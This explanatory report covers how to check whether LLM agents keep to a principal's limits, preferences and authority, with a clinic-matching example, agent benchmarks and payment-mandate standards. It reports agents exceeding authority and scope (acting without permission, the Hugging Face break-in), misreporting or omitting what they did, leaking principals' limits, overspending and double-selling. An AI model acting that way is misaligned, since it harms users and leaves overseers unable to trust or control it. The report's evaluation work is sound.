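# Checking whether LLM agents respect a user's preferences and limits

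## What is being checked, and for whom

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce more of it. An LLM becomes an agent when it can also act for someone, for example by using an email account, a payment card or a booking system to apply for a job, dispute a bill or sell a bicycle. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, though an individual who gives it instructions is more naturally called its user. Checking an agent means comparing what it did with what its principal asked for, using records that do not depend on the agent's own account. Much of the method comes from the law of agency and from matching theory, the part of economics that studies who ends up with whom when both sides have a say.

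The companies that build these systems have not solved the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release, partly because in internal tests it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### Delegation

In 1973 the economist Stephen Ross defined an agency relationship as one in which the agent "acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for" the principal in some domain of decisions. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, start from that definition and argue that LLMs are bringing the word "agent" back to its original sense of a proxy. They expect this to lead to markets in which people on both sides send agents to settle the terms among themselves. A bad result in such a market may be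 caused by the user's own agent, by someone else's agent, or by no single agent.

The principal gives the agent an aim, preferences, limits, and authority to commit. If the task is to sell a bicycle, the aim is the sale, and the preferences might be for more money and for a buyer who collects this week rather than next. Some limits are hard, meaning that the agent may never break them, such as no sale under $250. Authority to commit is the power to agree to a sale in the owner's name so that the owner is bound by it. The agent also receives private information, because it must know the $250 floor to respect it, and it could then reveal that figure to a buyer.

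Authority is probably the part users are most likely to leave vague. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) defines it exactly in a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, where LLM agents negotiate refunds, deposits and sales for a simulated principal whose mandate has two thresholds. For the bicycle, they might be $300 and $250. The agent may accept $300 or more on its own, but must refuse anything below $250. For offers in between, it must ask first, which takes one turn in the conversation, and may accept if the principal says yes.

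An agent that asked about everything would be of little use. In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said developers have to find the line between "staying within scope" and a "laziness" that makes a model give up when a task hits friction. Liu found a similar tradeoff. With prompts from an earlier study of loyalty, one of the models in the benchmark committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

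### Two clinics and four applicants

The rest of this report uses one small example. Four applicants, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, want posts at two clinics, North and South. Each applicant and clinic has its own agent, so the clinics are principals too.

| Participant | Can take on | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 post | South, North |
| Ben | 1 post | North, South |
| Cara | 1 post | North, South |
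| Dev | 1 post | North |
| North | 2 applicants | Ana, Cara, Ben, Dev |
| South | 1 applicant | Ben, Ana, Cara, Dev |

The right-hand column holds the preference lists, which give only an order. Ana's list ranks South above North, but we can't tell from it whether she would be mildly disappointed or miserable at North, or whether a higher salary there would change her mind.

A partner is acceptable to a participant who would rather have that partner than none. In this example, each participant lists all of their acceptable partners and no others. Dev lists only North, and so would rather have no post than one at South. Ben and Cara prefer North to South but would take South over no post. Both clinics rank Dev last but list all four applicants, so either clinic would rather give Dev a post than leave it empty.

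The middle column shows capacity, the largest amount a principal can take on. The unit here is posts or people, but it would be money for a shopper and hours for someone whose agent fills a calendar.

There are three posts and four applicants, so at least one applicant will not get a post, however good the agents are. The preferences also conflict. Ana's first choice of clinic is South, but South ranks Ben first, and Ben would rather be at North.

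### Three questions

Once the agents have finished and everybody has an answer, asking whether Ana's agent "did well" combines three questions that can have different answers.

*Did the agent keep to the limits?* North's agent breaks a limit if it signs contracts with three applicants, however much North likes all three. Limits can apply to conduct as well as results. In 47% of the situations in Liu's benchmark, the principal forbids the agent to mention a particular sensitive fact. An agent that mentions it breaks the limit, even if doing so gets an excellent price.

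*Did the agent follow the stated preferences*, meaning what the principal told it about which outcomes they like better? This is harder to check. Suppose Ana ends up at North. Her agent may have turned down an offer from South, which goes against her list, or South may never have been willing to hire her, and North was the best post she could get. Her contract looks the same either way. To distinguish the two cases, a checker must know whether South would have preferred Ana to the person it hired, which is the idea behind the stability test in matching theory. Dev's case is simpler. An agent that signs Dev up at South has contradicted Dev's list regardless of the clinics' preferences, and has also broken a hard limit if Dev told it never to accept South.

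*Did the user get what they wanted?* The answer can be no even when the agent behaves perfectly, because there may be too few posts or Ana's list may have left out something she cared about. The answer can also be yes by luck. Suppose Ana's agent never read her list, applied to South because it came up first in a search, and got her the post. Ana would be delighted, but she would be unwise to use that agent again.

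One negotiation from Liu's benchmark shows how far apart the answers can be. A fictional internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent, running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the model with the best overall score in the study, asked for $165 and in the same breath threatened a formal complaint if the two sides could not agree on $145 or more. The provider settled at $145. The agent had kept to the price limit, to the dollar. It had also told the other side exactly where the limit was, and after that the provider had no reason to pay a cent more. (Liu scripts the other side to exploit such a slip every time. LLM negotiators often fail to, so the damage would usually be smaller in a negotiation between two of today's agents.)

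Liu takes the standard of conduct from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of what a human agent owes a principal, and turns five of its duties into checks. Three of them count towards the main score: never agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit, staying within the authority granted, and keeping the principal's confidences. The 17 models in the study reached 13,755 agreements in total, and 48% involved at least one breach of these three duties. The rate was 18% for the best model and 96% for the worst. Sixteen of the 17 models disclosed the principal's limit more often than they broke it.

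The 48% is not an estimate for the agents that most people use, because Liu left out the leading commercial systems and tested only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in invented scenarios with a simulated principal. The figure does show that a closed deal is poor evidence of good service, since anyone counting deals would have scored all of these as successes. Counting deals can also mark a faithful agent as a failure, because in a tenth of the scenarios no deal within the mandate exists and the agent should return without one.

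### Why the agent's own report is not enough

An agent's own report of how things went is another output of the system under test, and there is direct evidence that such reports can be wrong.

Besides the trouble with permission, GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than its predecessor, and Reuters reports that it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. OpenAI held that model back and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The newer model still had the problem. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety document for the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). At the clinics, for example, Ana's agent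 might tell her that it has secured her a post at North without mentioning that her application to South never went through.

Misreporting can also undermine the user's consent. In Liu's benchmark, agents sometimes asked the user to approve an amount that the other side had not offered. This happened in at most 7% of negotiations for most models, but in 27% for gpt-oss-20b. Liu does not count it as a breach, since the agent may only have been asking permission to propose that amount. Even so, a user who thinks the other side has already made the offer is giving approval based on a false belief.

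Honesty would not be enough either. Ana's agent has access to the messages it sends and receives, but not to South's ranking or the messages South's agent sends to Ben's. It may therefore be wrong when it honestly reports that North was the best post available.

### What evidence can settle them

The most solid evidence is the commitments agents make, such as signed contracts, bookings and payments. The other party usually holds a copy, so an agent cannot credibly deny them. These records are enough to check many limits. For example, counting North's contracts shows whether North's agent exceeded its capacity.

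Commitments don't show how the agent arrived at them. Checking that requires the action log, an ordered record of every message, offer, approval and use of a tool. The software around the agent should write the log, because otherwise the agent is still reporting on itself. The log shows whether South's offer was still open when Ana's agent accepted North, and whether the agent asked before it committed her. Liu computes all the main scores from logs and hidden labels, without a second model as judge. Liu's program finds leaks by searching the messages for distinctive strings, such as an account balance, or for the limit next to words like "lowest", so it misses secrets that the agent paraphrases.

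A good test result for the model is probably not a substitute for the log. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Mint reports that staying within scope was one of the two areas in which it had got worse. These are OpenAI's tests of its own models, but they suggest that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next.

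Ana can't see some of the information she would need to check her agent. Its log may contain a refusal from South, but whether a more diligent agent could have won her the post depends on how South ranks her and whom it hired instead. In real life, South has little reason to tell her. An experimenter who invents the participants and assigns their preferences knows all of this. That is a large part of why researchers work with artificial markets, as Hoshino and colleagues do when they have LLM agents match workers to jobs, pupils to high schools and children to nurseries. However, such an experiment shows how a model behaves in the experimenter's market, not in Ana's, where she may be able to verify only part of what happened.

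All of this evidence has to be compared with the instructions that applied when the agent acted, because principals change their minds. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that models reached after such a change satisfied only the old limit. Someone checking those agreements against the original instructions would have passed them. The wording of the instructions matters as much as their date. Ana might reasonably tell her agent, "Find me something good, South if possible," but no program can compare that with a log until somebody has decided what "good" and "if possible" rule out.

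## Writing preferences and limits as conditions a program can test

A specification is a written list of conditions that a checker uses to test what an agent did. Each condition has to state which records it applies to and what must be true of them. In *ChinaTravel*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote such conditions for travel requests, many of which were collected from real people. If a traveller wants to spend at most 1,000 yuan on meals, their program adds up the cost of every activity in the itinerary labelled breakfast, lunch or dinner and compares the total with 1,000. Writing this condition meant deciding that a drink in a bar doesn't count as a meal. It also meant deciding where the prices come from, because an agent can meet any budget by misreporting costs. In one of their measures, Shao and colleagues therefore give credit for meeting a user's limits only if the itinerary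 also agrees with the database of real trains, hotels and restaurants.

### From an instruction to a specification

The first step is to split the instruction into separate statements and sort them. Each statement can be a hard limit, a ranking, a trade-off (how much of one thing the user would give up for another) or a permission, and a program tests each kind differently. A test of a hard limit returns pass or fail. Shao and colleagues treat softer wishes, such as seeing as many sights as possible, as quantities to maximise or minimise, so one itinerary can do better than another on them but none can fail. To test a permission, the program needs the action log. Words like "must" and "ideally" help sort the statements, but people use both loosely, so the user should confirm the result.

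A condition also needs to specify its units, its time window and what counts as a commitment. For example, North has a limit of two applicants. If North's agent sends three offers because it expects one refusal, and gets one, it has kept to a limit on signed contracts but broken a limit on offers. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between constraints on the goal and constraints on what happens on the way there. A checker can test "no more than two contracts at the end" on the final records, but it needs the whole log to test "never more than two offers open at once".

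Then the writer marks what the user left open, which is hard because a sensible default is always available. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) shows one way to do it. Its instructions to a shopping agent describe a consultant who wants headphones for long flights, state that the consumer "has not given you a specific dollar budget", and forbid the agent to make one up. Users also leave some things unsaid because they seem too obvious. The travel-planning system in *ATLAS* (2025) separates the explicit constraints in a request from implicit ones, such as the rule that a trip ends in the city where it began. It makes sense for a specification to separate them too, since the user has never agreed to the implicit ones, and someone who is emigrating would want that rule deleted.

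The last step before the agent starts is to test the list for contradictions. In one of Huang and colleagues' puzzles, a red block sits on a blue one, and the task is to reverse them. They add the condition that no stack may be more than one block high. Each requirement is reasonable, but no plan can satisfy both. A solver, a program that searches for any way to meet a set of conditions, can detect this. It can also check the conditions against what is currently for sale, since a consistent list may still exclude every available option. Users of solver-based travel planners often have to revise such requests over several rounds, according to *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026). This is tedious, but otherwise the agent has to decide for itself which condition to drop.

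### What each form of preference settles

Rankings and trade-offs can take several forms, and some of them tell a checker much more than others.

| Form | Example | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Ben: North, then South | Which of any two listed options he prefers |
| Ranking with ties | "North and South are equally good" | The same, and that either choice is fine where options tie |
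| Incomplete list | Three flats ranked out of ten | The order of those three, and nothing about the other seven unless the specification fixes what absence means |
| Partial order | "A over B, B over C, D over C" | Whatever follows from a chain of statements, such as A over C, but not A against D |
| Numerical values | "A garden is worth ten minutes of travel" | The order, and how much of one thing makes up for another |

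*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) sets out the first four forms and considers, for each, when a question has a determined answer. A question is undetermined if the stated preferences don't settle it, so a checker needs three possible results: yes, no and undetermined. A tie doesn't make a question undetermined, because a user who says that two flats are equally good has allowed the agent to take either. A user who has never compared the flats hasn't given that permission.

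Incomplete lists cause the most trouble because they can sensibly be read in two ways. Matching theory conventionally treats a missing option as unacceptable, and the clinic example does the same. But if somebody ranks the three phones they saw in a shop, their opinion of a fourth is unknown. The specification has to state which reading applies, or the same purchase will pass one checker and fail another.

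Numerical values resolve the most questions about what a user prefers, but they are also the hardest for the user to provide. The user may never have thought about how many minutes a garden is worth, and may give a different number next week.

### Preferences over groups

A principal with several places faces a further problem. North's list ranks individuals (Ana, Cara, Ben, Dev), but North hires a pair.

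Economists used to treat a college with several places as if it were several colleges with one place each. Alvin Roth (1985) pointed out that the standard model never specified which groups of students a college prefers, so nobody could say whether a college preferred one outcome to another. He proposed a modest link between a college's ranking of individual students and its preferences over groups. Preferences over groups are responsive if, whenever two groups differ in a single member, the college prefers the group with the better-ranked member. An empty place counts as a member, so North would rather fill a place with any acceptable student than leave it empty.

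Four applicants form six possible pairs, which gives 15 comparisons between pairs. Responsiveness determines which pair North prefers in 14 of them. For example, North must prefer {Ana, Ben} to {Cara, Dev}, because replacing Ana with Cara makes the pair worse and replacing Ben with Dev makes it worse still. The exception is {Ana, Dev} against {Cara, Ben}, North's first and fourth choices against its second and third. Replacing Ana with Cara makes the pair worse, but replacing Dev with Ben makes it better, and a ranking of individual applicants doesn't show which change matters more to North.

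Suppose North rates the four applicants 10, 6, 5 and 2, in the order of its list, and values a pair at the sum of the two scores. Then {Ana, Dev} is worth 12 and {Cara, Ben} 11. If the ratings are 10, 9, 8 and 1 instead, {Ana, Dev} is worth 11 and {Cara, Ben} 17. Both sets of scores are responsive and fit the same ranking, but they lead to different hires.

A program can find the comparisons that responsiveness determines by sorting each group from best to worst and comparing the groups position by position. If one group is at least as good in every position and better in at least one, the principal prefers it. If each group is better in some position, responsiveness doesn't determine which one the principal prefers. Relying only on the comparisons that responsiveness determines amounts to assuming what *Strategyproof Pareto-Stable Mechanisms for Two-Sided Matching with Indifferences* (2017)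 calls minimally responsive preferences.

How to treat an undetermined pair depends on the purpose. Aziz, Seedig and von Wedel (2015), in *On the Susceptibility of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, study when a college can gain by lying about its preferences, and they don't count a swap from the second and third choices to the first and fourth as a gain. That caution suits their question, but in an audit of North's agent, treating the pairs as equal would let the agent choose either pair without North's permission. It is safer to record the question as undetermined and check the log for a message asking North. This check is useful because Hosseini and colleagues found that LLMs usually fill this gap with their own assumption.

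Responsiveness is an assumption that fails when people are worth more in combination. If Ana and Cara are nurses, Ben is a doctor, and North needs one nurse and one doctor, North prefers {Ana, Ben} to {Ana, Cara} even though it ranks Cara above Ben. No ranking of individuals can express that, so the specification needs a separate condition, such as "at least one doctor".

### Finding a flat for Cara

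Suppose Cara has taken a job at North and tells her agent, "Find me a flat under 1,200 a month, close to work, ideally with a garden." Almost every term in this request needs to be defined before a program can test it. Does the 1,200 include service charges or electricity? Is "close" a distance or a travel time, and is it a limit or only a preference? Would a shared garden count? Does "find" include signing a lease? After a short exchange with Cara, the specification might look like this.

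| What Cara said | Kind | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "under 1,200 a month" | Hard limit | Rent plus compulsory charges is below 1,200 a month; energy bills don't count |
| "close to work" | Hard limit and ranking | The journey to North by public transport, arriving at 8:30 on a weekday, takes at most 35 minutes; shorter is better |
| "ideally with a garden" | Trade-off | A private garden makes up for 10 minutes of travel, but the 35-minute limit stays |
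| "find me" | Permission | The agent may search, write to landlords and book viewings; it may not apply, pay or sign |
| (added when asked) | Hard limit | The tenancy starts between 1 and 15 March |
| (implied, then confirmed) | Ranking | Lower cost is better if all else is equal |
| (left open) | Undetermined | How much more she would pay for a shorter journey |

Now suppose that the agent finds four flats with suitable dates. The last column takes 10 minutes off the journey for a garden.

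| Flat | Monthly cost | Journey | Garden | Adjusted journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,150 | 30 min | Yes | 20 min |
| B | 1,050 | 25 min | No | 25 min |
| C | 1,230 (rent 1,190, service charge 40) | 15 min | Yes | 5 min |
| D | 1,180 | 28 min | No | 28 min |

Flat C fails, though an agent that looked only at the advertised rent would have put it near the top of the list. Flat D is within the limits, but A and B are both cheaper and have a shorter adjusted journey, so an agent that recommends D while either is available has gone against Cara's stated preferences. The specification doesn't rank A against B, because A has the shorter adjusted journey, B costs 100 less, and Cara hasn't said how she would weigh journey time against cost.

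The gaps in the specification determine when the agent must ask Cara. It must ask before taking any step outside its permissions, such as paying a holding deposit, and before discarding a flat for a reason the specification leaves undetermined. If no flat passes, it must go back to her instead of relaxing a limit. If an advert leaves out a fact, such as the service charges, the agent should ask the landlord. The agent can avoid constantly interrupting Cara by showing her A and B side by side in a shortlist, which lets her choose without a separate message. The log will show whether she saw both before the agent rejected one.

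### Rules written by hand, extracted by a model, or left to a judge

A person can write the conditions in Cara's table as code, or a model can extract them from the instruction for the user to confirm. A model can also act as judge, reading the instruction and the log and deciding whether the agent complied, without any formal conditions.

Handwritten rules are the easiest to trust. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compares a person's and an LLM's versions of a rule for a tool that looks up a customer's details. Both are correct, but the LLM's is much longer because it repeats checks that belong to other tools, which matters if a user has to read and approve it. The weakness of handwritten rules is their limited coverage. Shao and colleagues point out that TravelPlanner, an earlier benchmark, checks five fixed kinds of requirement and can't express a limit on restaurant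 spending, even though its itineraries contain the price of every meal. They instead offer a small language of building blocks, so that each new condition doesn't need a new program.

Extraction by a model scales better, but its reported accuracy depends heavily on the measure used. *RECON* (2026), which extracts constraints from software, uses three. Precision is the share of extracted constraints that are correct, recall is the share of required constraints that the model found, and strict accuracy is the share of cases in which the whole set is right. Strict accuracy is the one that matters to Cara, since a single missing limit can cost her the deposit. It is also much harder to achieve. If a model gets each condition right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all eight conditions in a list right only about 66% of the time.

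The errors also follow a pattern. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a model working on engineering documents kept more than 94% of the requirements that corresponded to valid formal constraints, but it often left out strict logical boundaries, such as conditions that prevent an endless loop. When translating requirements into formal queries, it got 77.8% right on a lenient count.

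Ordinary requests seem to be harder. In the *ChinaTravel* experiments, models reproduced the structure of a condition 93% of the time when they had seen the pattern before and 12% of the time when they hadn't, and unfamiliar patterns made up 84% of cases. Some conditions also depend on knowledge that the user takes for granted. For example, a parent who says their children can't eat spicy food is ruling out Sichuan restaurants without naming them. GPT-4o got 53% of such inferences right and DeepSeek-V3 got 76%. Current models would probably do better than these older ones, but one failure is worth guarding against in any model. When a syntax checker sent errors back for correction, three smaller models produced fewer conditions with each round. The error count fell partly because conditions had disappeared, so a specification that runs without errors may be missing the difficult conditions.

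Newer models still have trouble with added conditions. Huang and colleagues added a one-sentence constraint to standard planning puzzles and asked models either to plan directly or to write a formal description for a solver. The share of correct plans often halved, and it fell by around 30% even for Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model they tested.

Getting the conditions right doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them, so testing only the conditions can miss large differences between models. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) tested two models on 50 TravelPlanner requests, with feedback on failed plans. Qwen3-4B, a small model, arrived at a set containing all the represented constraints in 84% of cases, but its final plans passed every check in only 16%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86% and 90%.

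Asking the user to confirm the extracted conditions should catch some errors. It will probably catch more wrong conditions than missing ones, since people are better at objecting to what they are shown. Showing borderline cases may work better than listing the conditions. If the program shows Cara that the service charge rules out flat C, she can see at once whether that is what she meant. She may still confirm something she doesn't really want, a problem covered in the section on false passes.

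A model acting as judge needs no formal specification, and in some tests it agrees closely with human reviewers. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged another model's work against explicit written criteria and agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the same judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the humans. Agreement is lower in looser setups. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), human reviewers agreed with a model's verdicts on web-browsing agents in 41 of 50 checks on single steps and 43 of 50 final evaluations.

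The accuracy of a model judge also depends on the kind of question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with the majority view of three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges did well on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read a file it shouldn't have. They struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, which required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined effect.

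A high rate of agreement can also mislead. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a formal check of whether the tool records supported an agent's answer. They agreed in 77.6% of 1,917 cases. But the formal check accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so two reviewers approving answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.09, compared with at least 0.90 for GPT-5.5 in *SkillForgeBench*. *AgentLTL* treats the judge as the stricter of the two, but its figures imply that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the formal check. The figures don't show which verdict was right.

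For Cara's flat, it makes sense for a program to check cost, journey time, dates and permissions, because the records contain these as numbers or named actions. A judge is useful for the few things no database field records. It could look at the photographs and answer only whether the advertised "garden" is a garden or a paved yard.

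## Checking budgets, capacities and other hard limits

A program can test most of Cara's conditions for a flat by checking one flat at a time. If an agent spends a budget over several purchases, the program must check them together, because a price that is within the budget alone can exceed it when added to the others. Limits on places, hours and stock work the same way.

### The running ledger

Suppose Cara gives her agent 500 to furnish the flat. The agent picks a desk for 180, a mattress for 220 and a chair for 150, and to save time it hands each purchase to a separate copy of itself. Each copy checks only its own price against the 500 and pays, so Cara spends 550.

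To prevent this, a program keeps a ledger of every commitment the agent has made on Cara's behalf, paid or unpaid. Before each new commitment, the program checks that C + x ≤ L, where C is the total already committed, x is the most the new commitment could cost, and L is the limit. The agent may go ahead only if this holds.

| Purchase | Already committed | Price | New total | Price alone against 500 | Ledger against 500 |
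|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 0 | 180 | 180 | Pass | Pass |
| Mattress | 180 | 220 | 400 | Pass | Pass |
| Chair | 400 | 150 | 550 | Pass | Fail |

A ledger doesn't help if all three copies read it at the same moment, because each will find a total of zero. The program therefore has to check the total and record the new commitment in one atomic step, which no other request can interrupt. The second copy then has to wait until the desk is in the ledger.

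Any two of these purchases together cost less than 500, so the order of the requests determines what Cara goes without. If the mattress and chair come first, they use up 370 and the desk purchase fails. The ledger keeps her within budget either way, but only her stated preferences can show whether she would rather do without a desk or a chair.

### What belongs in the ledger

An offer belongs in the ledger as soon as the other side can accept it. If Cara's agent bids 220 for a used mattress on each of two websites, hoping to win one, it has put 440 of her money at risk. The entry can come out when the offer expires, the other side rejects it or the agent withdraws it, but not just because the seller hasn't replied. This rule is cautious and can make an agent miss opportunities. North's agent, with two places to fill, could have only two job offers open at once and might lose its third-choice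 candidate while waiting for an answer.

Refunds need the opposite treatment. If Cara returns the desk and the shop promises her 180, the ledger should keep counting the 180 as spent until the money arrives. Otherwise the agent could spend it on the chair, and her total would be back at 550 if the shop withdrew the refund. The specification also has to state whether a refund restores the budget at all, since some people set a limit on what they spend and others on what leaves their account.

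Fees are easy to miss because they often appear late. The amount to reserve is the most the purchase could cost, including delivery, tax and currency conversion. Benchmarks can also miss extra charges. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model extracts the price from the negotiation, with instructions to ignore add-ons such as warranties. In one example in the instructions, a seller offers a car for $15,500 and an extended warranty for $1,200. A buyer with a budget of $16,000 who took both would overspend by $700, but the recorded price would be within budget.

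When checking a user's hours, the program has to compare each new booking with every existing one for overlap, as well as add up the total. An agent that books two one-hour meetings for a user with ten free hours stays within the total, but it has still broken a limit if both meetings start at nine.

When several agents share a limit, they can use one ledger or split the limit between them. Splitting is simpler because no agent has to track what the others use. But if Cara's three copies had allowances of 200, 200 and 100, none could buy the 220 mattress, even with the whole 500 unspent. A shared ledger avoids this, provided every agent has to use it.

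### One item, two buyers

An agent that promises the same tablet to two people has overcommitted its stock, just as it might overspend a budget. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake in a simulated second-hand market where LLM agents both buy and sell. The simulator records who owns each item, its condition, and what the owner has already promised, so a program can check each claim or deal against those records.

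Three markets of 100 agents each ran for 30 simulated days. Each market was then copied, and the model under test controlled 20 of the agents in the copy for another seven days. Testing five models in each market with three sets of instructions (ordinary, with deadlines, and with orders to exploit other traders) took 45 runs. Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so sellers had to keep track of their own promises.

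Under ordinary instructions, every model tried to commit one item to several buyers. Of 71 such attempts, 58 reached the last of the five stages that Wang and colleagues track. In the deadline condition, where agents had to make at least three sales in five days and two purchases in three days, attempts rose to 107, and 95 reached the last stage. Part of the increase came from a rise in agreed deals, from 1,457 to 1,921, but attempts per hundred agreed deals also rose, from about 4.9 to 5.6.

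The market's completion rate revealed little about whether buyers got what was advertised. Under ordinary instructions, 86% of agreed deals were marked "completed", which required only that both agents confirm them. Among the deals in which the tested model was selling, 15% were marked completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When agents were told to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33%, but the overall completion rate fell only to 83%.

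These are single runs of an invented market. Many real shops would reserve the item automatically, but Wang and colleagues deliberately left this out because people who arrange sales by message have no such protection.

### Blocking a commitment or auditing it afterwards

The ledger can be used to block any payment by the agent that would break the limit, or to audit the records later and report what went wrong.

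A hard limit has to be enforced outside the model. Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents, "Do not exceed this budget under any circumstances," and some exceeded it anyway. A card with a spending cap works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions or a seller has tricked it. The cap is also ordinary software, so a tester can directly try edge cases such as a total exactly at the cap, a total one cent over it, or two requests at the same instant.

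A spending cap only limits the total. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) also checked individual charges. It gave 12 models a wallet and 80 payment tasks each, most of which involved buying data to answer a financial question. The sellers were simulated, but the payments were real transfers of a digital dollar. A program compared every charge with the seller's quote, what the seller delivered, and the agent's own expense report.

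In one task, the client had set a budget of $0.024. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had each spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for a document they had already bought. Sonnet paid another $0.001, for a total of $0.013. Opus refused and bought the document from a different seller for $0.010, for a total of $0.022. A spending cap would not have stopped either model, since both stayed within budget. Chen and colleagues passed Opus and failed Sonnet for the duplicate payment, even though Sonnet's client ended up with more money left. That seems right, because paying twice would be expensive with larger invoices. Across the 80 tasks, each model met nine such requests. Opus paid none and Sonnet paid all nine, yet Sonnet passed all 27 tasks in the group designed around tight budgets.

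Duplicate payments and payments above the listed price were the main fault in 110 of the 175 failed runs. To catch them, the ledger must record the item and the quoted price as well as the amount paid.

| What went wrong | Spending cap | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Three purchases add up to 550 | Stops the third | Finds it after the money has gone |
| Agent pays one invoice twice, within budget | Misses it | Finds it if the ledger lists items |
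| Agent promises a purchase by email | Misses it until payment | Finds it if the log includes email |
| Agent tries to overspend and the cap stops it | Works | Finds the attempt only if the log keeps refused requests |

The last row matters because an agent's accounts can show no overspending even if it repeatedly tried to exceed its cap. Wang and colleagues count an attempt even when the platform blocks it.

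A check meant to block violations can also test the wrong thing. In the first 30 days of Wang and colleagues' markets, the platform refused listings whose titles failed a check against the seller's inventory. In the market run by GPT-5.4-mini, agents made 225 attempts to list items they didn't own, and 205 of those listings appeared anyway. An audit against the full ownership records found them only after buyers could see them.

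For Cara's furniture, it makes sense to use both a block on total spending, because money is hard to get back, and an audit to check for duplicates and review prices and promises.

### Signed payment mandates

A spending cap can block a payment, but it gives a shop or bank no information about what the user wanted. Payment companies are trying to provide that information with payment mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised that others can check before the payment goes through.

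One prominent design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has given to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for standards that replace passwords. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate covers how they want to pay, including the amount and timing. Both start out "open", containing the user's conditions but no particular basket of goods. Once the agent has settled on a basket, they become "closed" and authorise a specific amount for it. Cara's open mandates might allow a desk for up to 250 on a particular card, and the closed ones would then cover one specific desk from one shop for 180. Altering a mandate after it is signed leaves evidence.

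Verifiable Intent, a companion system that Mastercard developed with Google, is meant to prove afterwards what the user approved. It ties the authorisation to the user's cryptographic key and shows each party only the part it needs. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, it also lets a merchant decide whether to ask the user for confirmation before an autonomous purchase.

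Even with signed mandates, somebody has to keep a ledger. If Cara signs three mandates for up to 250 each, her agent can make all three purchases with a valid signature and still spend 550 in total. The shops probably can't add up the total, since each has only its own part of the record, so Cara's wallet or the bank that issued her card would have to do it. This matters most for the "Human Not Present" payments that Google added in version 0.2 of AP2, where an agent acts on instructions the user gave in advance, such as to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

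The standards are also unfinished. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as contributions for a working group to build on. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that the group would review and develop them.

In August, about two dozen companies formed a group to standardise authorisation for agent payments (Adams, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, 2026). In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International launched a framework for recognising trusted agents, under which each company keeps its own risk controls (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026). EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, is working on a way for merchants and card issuers to share what a consumer authorised, which they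 don't routinely do today (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). PYMNTS thinks that probably no single standard will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). For now, a user whose agent pays through several systems shouldn't assume that any of them tracks total spending.

### How often agents break a price limit

Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain with each other over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost, and at that lowest budget no deal could satisfy both sides. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, accepted a price above its budget in 11.8% of all negotiations, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. The rates for the other seven models ranged from 0.4% to 4.8%.

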